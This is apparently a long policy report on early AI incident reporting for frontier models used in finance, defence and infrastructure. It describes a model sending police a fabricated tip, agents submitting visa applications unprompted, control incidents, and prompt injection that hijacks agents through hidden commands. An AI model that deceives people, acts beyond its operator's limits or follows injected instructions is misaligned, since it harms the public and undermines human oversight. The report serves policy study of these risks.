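# Frontier AI in commercial, defence and critical infrastructure systems: why regulators want to identify risks early

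## Frontier AI, critical infrastructure and early risk identification

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies train them, and banks, armed forces, energy companies and government departments use them, often where a mistake can do serious harm. Regulators used to learn about failures after the harm was done. Since 2023, more of them have wanted to know what a model can do before it goes on sale, and to hear early about failures and near misses in tests and control rooms. Early risk identification is a loose name for this effort. Much of the debate is about who must report to whom, how soon, and what legal risk they take by reporting.

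### Models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in a passage of text and predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, then the one after that. It learns its rules in training instead of following ones written by programmers. An algorithm runs the model over an enormous collection of examples and adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the company rewards the kinds of answer it wants and penalises the others. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try.

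A language model acquires its abilities through training, without its developer specifying each one. The developer therefore has to test the model to find out whether it can write working attack code, whereas a turbine maker knows what its turbine can do because it designed the turbine to do it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applies the word "frontier" to highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that might turn out to be safe because rules have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper therefore suggests starting with models that advance the state of the art, and treating the computing power used in training as a first rough marker. It leaves out narrow systems, even hazardous ones,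 because they call for their own targeted rules. One such system is a drug-discovery program that found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for toxic molecules. Anderljung, Barnhart and their colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. Later laws draw the line by training compute, company revenue or capability.

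A model such as GPT-5 is one part of a product such as ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the bank, utility, hospital or ministry that uses it in its own work. There are often other firms between them, such as a company that sells a customer-service chatbot running on the developer's model.

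An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent's wrong command takes effect at once, without a person having to act on it first, as they would with a chatbot's answer. If the agent's tools are connected to operational technology (the computers and controllers that run valves, turbines and switches), a wrong command has physical effects.

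### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose disruption would seriously harm security, the economy, health or safety. The American, European, British and Australian lists of critical sectors all include energy, health, transport and water, but they differ on other sectors, partly because the legal tests vary.

The American test for critical infrastructure, which dates from 2001, is strict on paper because the loss of the system must have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. But the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) counts 16 sectors under it, from dams to shopping and entertainment venues. Australia's test is less strict. According to the country's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, an extended outage need only have a significant effect on the nation's social or economic wellbeing,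 and the law covers 11 sectors, including higher education and groceries. The British definition, set out in NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure*, includes essential workers as part of the infrastructure but does not treat everything within a sector as critical.

The lists also have different purposes. The American list organises largely voluntary cooperation between government and infrastructure owners, while the European list helps determine which organisations must meet the cybersecurity requirements of the NIS2 directive. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors* explains that this also depends on an organisation's size and criticality.

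Countries differ on whether and how they treat space as critical infrastructure. NCSC Ireland's *NIS 2 Sectors in scope* lists it among the European sectors of high criticality. Australia names space technology as a sector, but the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *SOCI Act 2018 for space technology* notes that the law defines no critical assets in it, so duties that depend on owning such an asset do not apply there. The United States has no space sector, though it counts satellite communications under communications. Britain made space a critical sector in 2015 and added no others until September 2024, when the government gave data centres the same status shortly after a proposal to invest nearly £4 billion in one of them. Data centres became the fourteenth British sector, by the count in Pinsent Masons' *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*. These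 lists reflect political as well as engineering decisions, and the same failure of the same model can fall under an infrastructure law in one country but not in another.

The American list of critical infrastructure sectors does not include AI. *The Invisible Backbone*, an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that it should, because a handful of providers build the models on which other sectors depend and a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it. When many operators rely on one supplier or model, they have a common dependency, and a single fault can reach all of them. Faults already spread through physical infrastructure. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to save the whole gas network, and carmakers stopped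 production. A shared model can also spread faults between sectors that have no physical connection, such as banking and health care.

### Who knows what

The private sector owns much of America's critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody has established the share, though policy papers often put it at 85 per cent. Federal efforts often depend on owners' willingness to report problems quickly, even when doing so may damage their reputation or bring legal consequences.

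When an operator adds an outside developer's model, knowledge of the system is split further. The developer has its test results and, if it hosts the agent, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. The operator has its own system logs and sees the failures that occur in daily work. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, describes this division of records and advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. The regulator sees neither set of records unless someone hands them over, which is why Anderljung and colleagues made "visibility" one of the building blocks of regulation.

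Three kinds of information can reach a regulator early. The first is the result of a pre-release evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer makes it available. One example is a test of hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a year earlier models were finding them in single and double digits. A utility that runs the vulnerable software needs such a result before attackers have an equally capable model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test performance often seems to overstate how useful a system is in real work, because the tests leave out much of the work's complexity. A regulator with only test results would know little about how the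 model behaves in a hospital.

The second kind is the developer's incident report. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks a limit that someone has set for it, and each law defines which incidents must be reported. On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, and the company later told the police what had happened. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said the tip had gone undetected for 72 days. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* that the company hid it for more than two months. The difference matters for the design of any reporting rule. A penalty can discourage concealment, but a deadline cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed, so the company also needs monitoring to detect incidents.

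The third kind comes from operators. Suppose a water company uses a model to advise on chemical dosing, the model recommends a dangerous dose, and an engineer catches the error. The company's report to its regulator would describe a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The developer may never learn of it. Operators, in turn, often don't learn what developers know. Participants in a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026 wanted stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Operators may also miss failures in their own systems. NIST (2026) ran three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, which produced a catalogue of gaps and repeated calls for guidance.

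A report here means a formal notice to a designated public authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, contrasts it with information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Companies have reason to prefer information sharing, since a formal notice can become evidence against whoever files it. Lawmakers can address this with a safe harbour, which legally limits how a report can be used against the filer. Confidentiality has been a contentious issue in the United States since March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the framework that had let infrastructure owners and officials discuss sensitive weaknesses in private.

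### Three risks

People use "AI risk" for events that have little in common. For reporting, it helps to keep three of them apart.

A model can fail at its job without being attacked or escaping its controls. According to TRT Haber, CNN reported in September 2026 on one such case, in which a US military AI system produced a false nuclear report about weapons components on a Chinese ship, and military aircraft took off before officials spotted the mistake. The operator is usually the first to see such a failure.

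A person can misuse a model to attack others. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, give the example of a state that uses many accounts with one AI provider to run hacking operations. The model may work exactly as the state wishes. The provider may notice odd patterns across the accounts and the victim sees an intrusion, but neither necessarily knows what the other has seen.

An agent can also exceed its limits unprompted. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). This type of event is called a control incident, in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. In a laboratory test, the developer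 is the operator. US agencies officially defined the term in October 2026.

The hard cases fall on the border between the last two risks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that an agent will read. The agent then does things its operator never wanted, but on someone else's instructions. The official American definition excludes such cases because it depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. These cases count as misuse instead. The Mitiga executive calls the exclusion a blind spot, and for the targeted company it is one, because the damage looks the same and the company may be unable to tell who or what gave the order.

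Official categories have not always followed these lines. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, proposed two groups: attacks on AI systems, and harm that AI systems cause, which included both misuse and malfunction. That split suits cybersecurity teams, who already know how to handle a stolen model or poisoned training data, but it is less useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether a bank's model gave bad advice or searched for passwords. In October 2026 NIST and two other agencies published separate guidance on agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation. However, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a part of its general incident-response guide that would still group misuse with malfunction.

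### The regulators

"Regulator" here covers several kinds of body, some of which have no power to issue orders. Sector supervisors watch over banks, power companies or water utilities and know the operators well. In the United States, each infrastructure sector also has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water, though much of the work these agencies lead is voluntary. Cyber agencies, such as the American CISA and the European ENISA, deal with attacks on computer systems across many sectors.

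AI institutes are newer and test the models themselves. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is part of NIST and helped write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as voluntary. The American institute's name now includes the words "super intelligence". An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed the US executive branch to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so American documents from that autumn use "SI" to refer to the same technology.

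Legislatures can turn a request for information into a legal duty, though they are not strictly regulators. Governments can also ask for information without a new law. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force agreed to develop ways for developers to give the government "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and other trouble. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

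## 2023 to early 2025: the case for reporting before harm

By 2023 many existing and proposed AI rules covered the use of models in particular settings, such as police forces or power plants. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules useful but expected them to miss some of the worst risks. A regulator can easily find a power company that uses a model but would struggle to find a criminal who uses the same one, and even the developer may not know what the model would let that criminal do. They argued that regulators should hear from developers before release because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread quickly.

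### Testing the premises

A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as its developer adds computing power and data, but its performance on a particular task can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A model's abilities can also grow after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a model does much better with a calculator and a search engine. Some faults are also discovered late. Years after GPT-3 came out, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

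In 2023, as the paper acknowledged, researchers already disputed whether models' abilities jump suddenly. The premise can still hold without such jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, and an ability that improves smoothly will still surprise a developer who never measured it.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own risk ratings, cited in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "low" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but rated the later o1 model, released in December 2024, "medium". OpenAI learned this by testing, as Anthropic did with the software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026. Both cases show that capabilities can develop quickly and that developers who test for them can find them in time to report them.

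The claim about misuse is the easiest of the three to defend, because it requires only that safeguards sometimes fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Harmful requests also often look innocent. A propagandist may type nearly the same words as a company that wants a persuasive memo, and the developer can't tell the two apart while building the model. A filter strict enough to stop the propagandist would also hinder the company.

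A failed safeguard does little damage, however, if the model adds nothing to what the user could already do. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm, so instructions that anyone can easily find elsewhere don't count. A useful report to a regulator should therefore state how much more the model helped the user than an ordinary search would have.

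The paper gives several examples of how quickly AI capabilities spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the trained model). Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind appears to have built a model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. The weakest example is Alpaca, an attempt by Stanford researchers to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. According to a footnote, later research suggested that the method doesn't match the larger model.

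Copying is common, but the harm it does is less certain. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence about the added risk of openly available model weights to justify restricting them. It wanted the government to keep that option open and gather better evidence for future decisions. That position is reasonable, and it strengthens the case for reporting, which could supply some of that evidence.

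### What follows from them

The premises support different kinds of report. A regulator needs test results before release and again afterwards, because capabilities can surprise developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment every three months or so. The regulator also needs to hear about incidents, because safeguards fail in use, and the paper raises the possibility of a duty to report accidents above a certain severity. Some of this information has to arrive before release, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Thieves can also steal a model before release, which is an argument for asking about security during development. A regulator can't ask for any of this until it knows who is training such models, hence the proposal for registration.

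The paper describes four ways to get the information: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports like those that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also warns that the regulator's files would attract spies. Officials should therefore collect only what they clearly need, set rules for how long they keep it, and show it to few people.

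As with incidents, a developer can't report a dangerous capability that it hasn't noticed, so the paper pairs reporting with pre-release evaluations and outside testers. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. This agreement doesn't show that the tests work, and the paper describes the methods as being at an early stage.

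Anderljung and colleagues went beyond reporting and discussed licences for both developing and releasing frontier models. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that licensing rules written too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and entrench the biggest companies. These objections apply less to reporting, since it doesn't stop the developer from going ahead. Reporting can still fail if the regulator lacks staff who understand the information they receive.

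### The American attempt

On October 30, 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The legal authority for requiring the reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industries that support national defence.

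The reporting threshold was 10^26 computational operations, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues had written that perhaps no existing model had reached that figure. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). Four times a year, a company would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. The same would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

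The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to fix it, and it had seven days to deal with any requests for clarification. The questions would have covered:

- training activities, under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
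- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

The Commerce Department was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

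Few companies would have had to report. According to the Federal Register text, the threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, and Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time, a trivial cost for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

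The rule had gaps as an early warning system, though, partly because of its legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented it as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. Officials wanted to know whether arms makers and cybersecurity firms would have enough good models to build on, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. Banks and hospitals that only used frontier models would not have had to report anything, so the government would not have learned about near misses in their daily work.

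The timetable was also slow. A company that decided on a new training run on April 16, the day after a filing date, could have waited until July 15 to report it, and would then have had another 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The rule set no separate deadline for incidents, so if an agent had broken out of a test environment that April, the government might not have heard until mid-August.

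The rule never took effect in this form. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies based on a mid-November copy, still listed it as a proposal. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order behind it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists that order in a single line among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, including others on diversity programmes, climate policy and Covid-19, and gives no reason specific to AI. The new order required two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress that March in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive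 Orders and Actions* (2025).

The first American attempt doesn't show whether early reporting works. The quarterly system never started, and outsiders can't judge whether companies' answers to the 2024 survey changed any decision, because the Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order revived some similar tasks, this time with voluntary oversight and no licensing.

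The repeal also left ordinary negligence law in place. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts consider what a reasonable company would have done, not only what its competitors usually do. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most other tugs had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one, and the court found a breach of duty. A court might apply the same reasoning to a developer that kept quiet about a known danger, but only after the harm had happened, which is the problem that early reporting is meant to solve.

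### Aviation and nuclear power

Advocates of early reporting often borrow from industries that have done it for decades. Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts frontier AI in a group he calls "security-critical", together with civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. He argues that the worst case in each could kill thousands of people in a short time.

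For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 American government study that estimated the worst reactor accident would cause 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 more from cancer. For Chernobyl, he cites an estimate of 4,000 cancer deaths. In aviation, the 1977 collision of two aircraft at Tenerife killed 583 people, and he reaches a death toll in the thousands only by including the attacks of September 11, 2001, which no system for reporting mechanical faults or pilot errors would have addressed.

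These numbers measure the hazard but not how many deaths reporting has prevented, which is what someone designing an AI rule would most like to know. That figure is hard to estimate even for aviation, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved over the same decades. The argument that industries with similar worst cases need similar reporting rules is therefore weaker than it looks, and equally dangerous industries can still need different remedies.

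The older industries do have a way to turn one company's incident into a change in everyone's practice. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates what happened, and the Federal Aviation Administration can then write new rules. Makers of aviation software must also document their work throughout the software's life so that an auditor can trace it. Kierans and colleagues argue that these requirements helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their liability. The aviation example suggests that an AI agency needs not only reports but also the power to investigate and a way to share what it learns with other developers and operators.

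Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Companies continued to comply formally, while a habit of "strategic overlooking" let serious safety problems persist. A regulator that checked only whether forms had been filed would have missed those problems. The same could happen with AI if developers learn to write reports that satisfy the rule but omit awkward information.

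AI differs from nuclear power and aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve central control and clear physical limits, which AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI with power stations. That answers the point about weapons, but a power station also has physical limits. It stays in one place, and its owner knows whether it is running. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open-weight model without telling the regulator or the developer. Developers also change their models far more often than manufacturers change an aircraft, so a lesson from one version may not apply to the next. People who misuse a model usually try to hide it, while a pilot reporting a faulty instrument has no such motive. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than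 those of a meltdown. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that safety methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in machine learning but remain workable only with continuous monitoring after release.

The most practical difference is in how a near miss is defined. Everyone in aviation would recognise one when two aircraft pass too close to each other, but AI has no equivalent. Ortega proposes that before releasing a frontier system to the public, the developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The argument would consist of specific claims, each with evidence. One might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit a vulnerability in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident.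 If the system helped a user of that kind to do this even once, the developer would have to report it, whether or not an attack followed.

The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response to limit the harm. It could then examine the system, with extensive access to its outputs and some access to its inner workings, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it found. Reports would arrive much faster than Commerce's quarterly notices, and the agency would have the power to act on them.

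However, developers would write the claims that the agency judged them against. A careful developer that made 50 precise claims would give itself 50 ways to have an incident, while a vague one would have few. Unless the agency set minimum claims, it would punish the careful developer. Ortega also limits the scheme to publicly deployed systems, although he says that it could in principle extend to internal use. The limit matters because, as Kierans and colleagues note, developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted during tests in 2026 might well have fallen outside the scheme.

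### When early reports pay

Without good figures from other industries, it helps to work out what would have to be true for early reporting to be worth the money. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose 40 operators use the same model, which has a flaw that none of them knows about. Each operator has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of losing $5 million because of the flaw, so their combined expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × $5 million, or $200,000 a day. If a reporting rule reveals the flaw 30 days sooner, and the warning lets operators avert half of the $6 million expected loss over that period, the expected saving is $3 million.

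The regulator can't tell in advance which report describes a real flaw. Suppose it receives 20 reports for every real flaw, and each costs $50,000 to write and assess. The 20 reports cost $1 million in total, and society still has a net gain of $2 million.

The result depends heavily on the number of false alarms. With 60 reports for every real flaw, the cost rises to $3 million and cancels the benefit. With more than 60, the rule loses money. The paperwork may be the smaller expense, because operators also have to act on warnings. If all 40 operators check their systems after each of the 20 reports, they will make 800 checks. At $2,500 each, those checks would use up the whole $2 million gain.

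| Invented case | Losses averted | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reports, 30 days' warning | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million gain |
| 60 reports, 30 days' warning | $3 million | $3 million | Break-even |
| 100 reports, 30 days' warning | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million loss |
| 20 reports, 10 days' warning | $1 million | $1 million | Break-even |
| 20 reports, 30 days' warning, each prompting 40 checks at $5,000 | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million loss |

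The saving depends largely on many operators using the same model. If only 13 operators used it, the saving would be $975,000, less than the cost of the original 20 reports. The regulator can also improve the result by sorting reports before passing them on, so that 40 companies don't interrupt their work for a minor fault.

Even a good reporting system would often look wasteful. In the example, the operators can expect only 1.2 losses over the 30 days. If losses are independent across operators, there is about a 30 per cent chance that nobody would have lost anything, with or without the report. Politicians who judged the rule by such a month would see costs and no benefit, while advocates could mistakenly credit the reports for the lack of losses. A regulator should therefore record how often a report led someone to find and fix a real flaw, which is easier to check than the number of disasters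 prevented.

### Models, uses or companies

The example assumes that the right people are already filing reports, but choosing them is harder, and the 10^26 threshold has been much criticised. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is a poor trigger because a system's abilities increasingly depend on other things, such as the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. More ordinary models will also cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

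Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used the same 10^26 figure. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. When critics complained that the bill would eventually cover far more than frontier models, its sponsors added a second condition, a minimum training cost of $100 million. Legislators can also widen coverage. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but also lets the European Commission designate models based on their capabilities or impact.

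Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating uses of AI can be even more onerous, because every business that adopts AI faces compliance costs, which will deter some from adopting it. They would rather regulate the companies that develop AI, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. That would cover unreleased models and risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. American financial and insurance law often works this way because products in those industries change faster than the companies that sell them.

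These triggers would cover many of the same companies at first. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and the Commerce Department expected at most 15 to exceed its thresholds. The companies covered by each trigger would differ more over time, and I think a spending trigger would then be better.

A threshold based on a company's spending keeps pace with the frontier more reliably than one based on a fixed number of operations. It would still miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, so a regulator would need the power to add companies on other evidence.

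A crude threshold does less harm when it triggers reporting than when it triggers a ban or a licence requirement, which could stop a harmless product by mistake. Under Commerce's proposal, companies that crossed the threshold would have to answer questions, which would take a few hundred hours a year. That burden is tolerable for a large company, even one included by mistake. But a threshold based on compute or developer spending would not cover a water company whose engineer catches a dangerous recommendation. Operators need a duty to report such near misses, and sector regulators are better placed to collect the reports because they already know the operators.

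The objection that the risks were speculative had some force in this period. Ortega, writing in 2025, accepted that publicly deployed systems did not yet appear to pose much danger. But uncertainty is a stronger reason to oppose a ban than to oppose requiring companies to report information. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are wary of burdensome rules, say the main task of frontier AI regulation for now is arguably to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about these risks.

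Taken too far, that reasoning would justify asking companies for everything. Two sensible limits are to ask only for information that could change a decision, such as whether to warn operators or demand a stronger safeguard, and to end the duty when it no longer applies. Commerce had included a modest version of the second limit, under which a company that reported no qualifying activity for seven quarters in a row could stop filing until it had some.

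## 2023 to 2026: language models in business and infrastructure

Requiring operators to report near misses is worthwhile only if they use language models for important work. By late 2026 many did, though mostly for office tasks and with a person making the final decision. The AI used with physical equipment, such as valves and turbines, was usually still older, narrower software.

### How many operators use them

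The fullest figures on AI use come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed the industry four times. The latest survey, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), drew 196 responses. Among the firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

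"AI" in those figures covers many kinds of software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing a US Treasury report, notes that banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for over a decade. A fraud detector takes in facts about a payment, such as its size and location, and returns a score, which may be wrong. A language model can fail in ways that a fraud detector can't, such as inventing a clause in a contract or obeying a command hidden in an email.

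Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 per cent of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most such systems, made up 17 per cent of uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The apparent tripling is uncertain because the categories differ and one survey counted systems while the other counted uses. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the questions also changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that answered the full survey. The ten biggest users accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of those that firms rated most important, so the results describe big banks better than small insurers.

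Many surveys also mix trials with daily use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) counts uses "at pilot stage or beyond", so a small trial counts the same as a company-wide rollout. On that measure, 79 per cent of firms used AI to automate internal processes, 75 per cent for software engineering, 74 per cent for customer support and 58 per cent for fraud detection. A 2025 MIT study, which Americans for Responsible Innovation cite, separated the stages and found that 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated generative AI tools built for company-wide use, but only 5 per cent had put one into production. Forty per cent had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT.

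Individual workers may use AI heavily even where their employer has no large AI system. In a 2025 survey, 51 per cent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. In 2024, 64 per cent of US federal employees told Ernst & Young that they used AI applications at least several times a week.

Adoption is much lower across the wider economy. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, showing that 20 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier and 7.7 per cent in 2021. The share ranged from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8 per cent. This figure is a rough guide to the spread of language models, since older software can sort text too.

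The figures for infrastructure are patchier. More than 60 per cent of EU companies in information and communication used AI in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, but that category includes both telecoms operators and software developers. Adoption among utilities was also relatively high. American energy companies have long applied machine learning to readings from meters, sensors and power plants, and generative AI has extended AI's uses to planning the grid and choosing sites for new equipment. In health, the US Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications. Comparable percentages for water companies and hospitals are hard to find, so a regulator deciding which of them should report AI failures would first have to ask which ones use the models.

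### From advice to control

Adoption figures also don't show how much authority a model has. It may advise a person, draft work that a person approves, act through tools, or run in a control loop, where its output moves a machine directly. These uses differ in who can stop a wrong output, which largely determines how much damage it does.

Most agents in British finance covered by the 2026 survey recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it and then carries it out. A chatbot can also refer a customer to someone better placed to help. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm in the FCA's testing that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to identify customers who might need a human adviser.

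Programming is the clearest example of drafting. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reports that its Copilot tool writes an average of 46 per cent of code across all programming languages. A programmer can read and test the draft, and discard it before putting it into use. But review takes time, and a tool that writes code faster than people can check it will weaken this safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2026 study by the security company Aikido in which 20 per cent of organisations reported serious security problems from AI-generated code.

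Agents that act through tools are now common, but firms limit what they can do. Eighty per cent of respondents to the full British survey had deployed agents of some kind, and another 14 per cent planned to within a year, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. Firms were willing to let agents help employees, write code and communicate with customers. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. The trade body techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes more active use, with deployments in fraud prevention, insurance, capital markets and payments. The two accounts are compatible if the agents mostly gather information and prepare the work while an employee gives the final instruction.

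In 2024, 2 per cent of AI uses were fully autonomous and 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The 2026 figure is also 2 per cent, but it counts firms rather than uses. Because a firm can have many uses, the matching figures do not show that autonomy has stood still since 2024.

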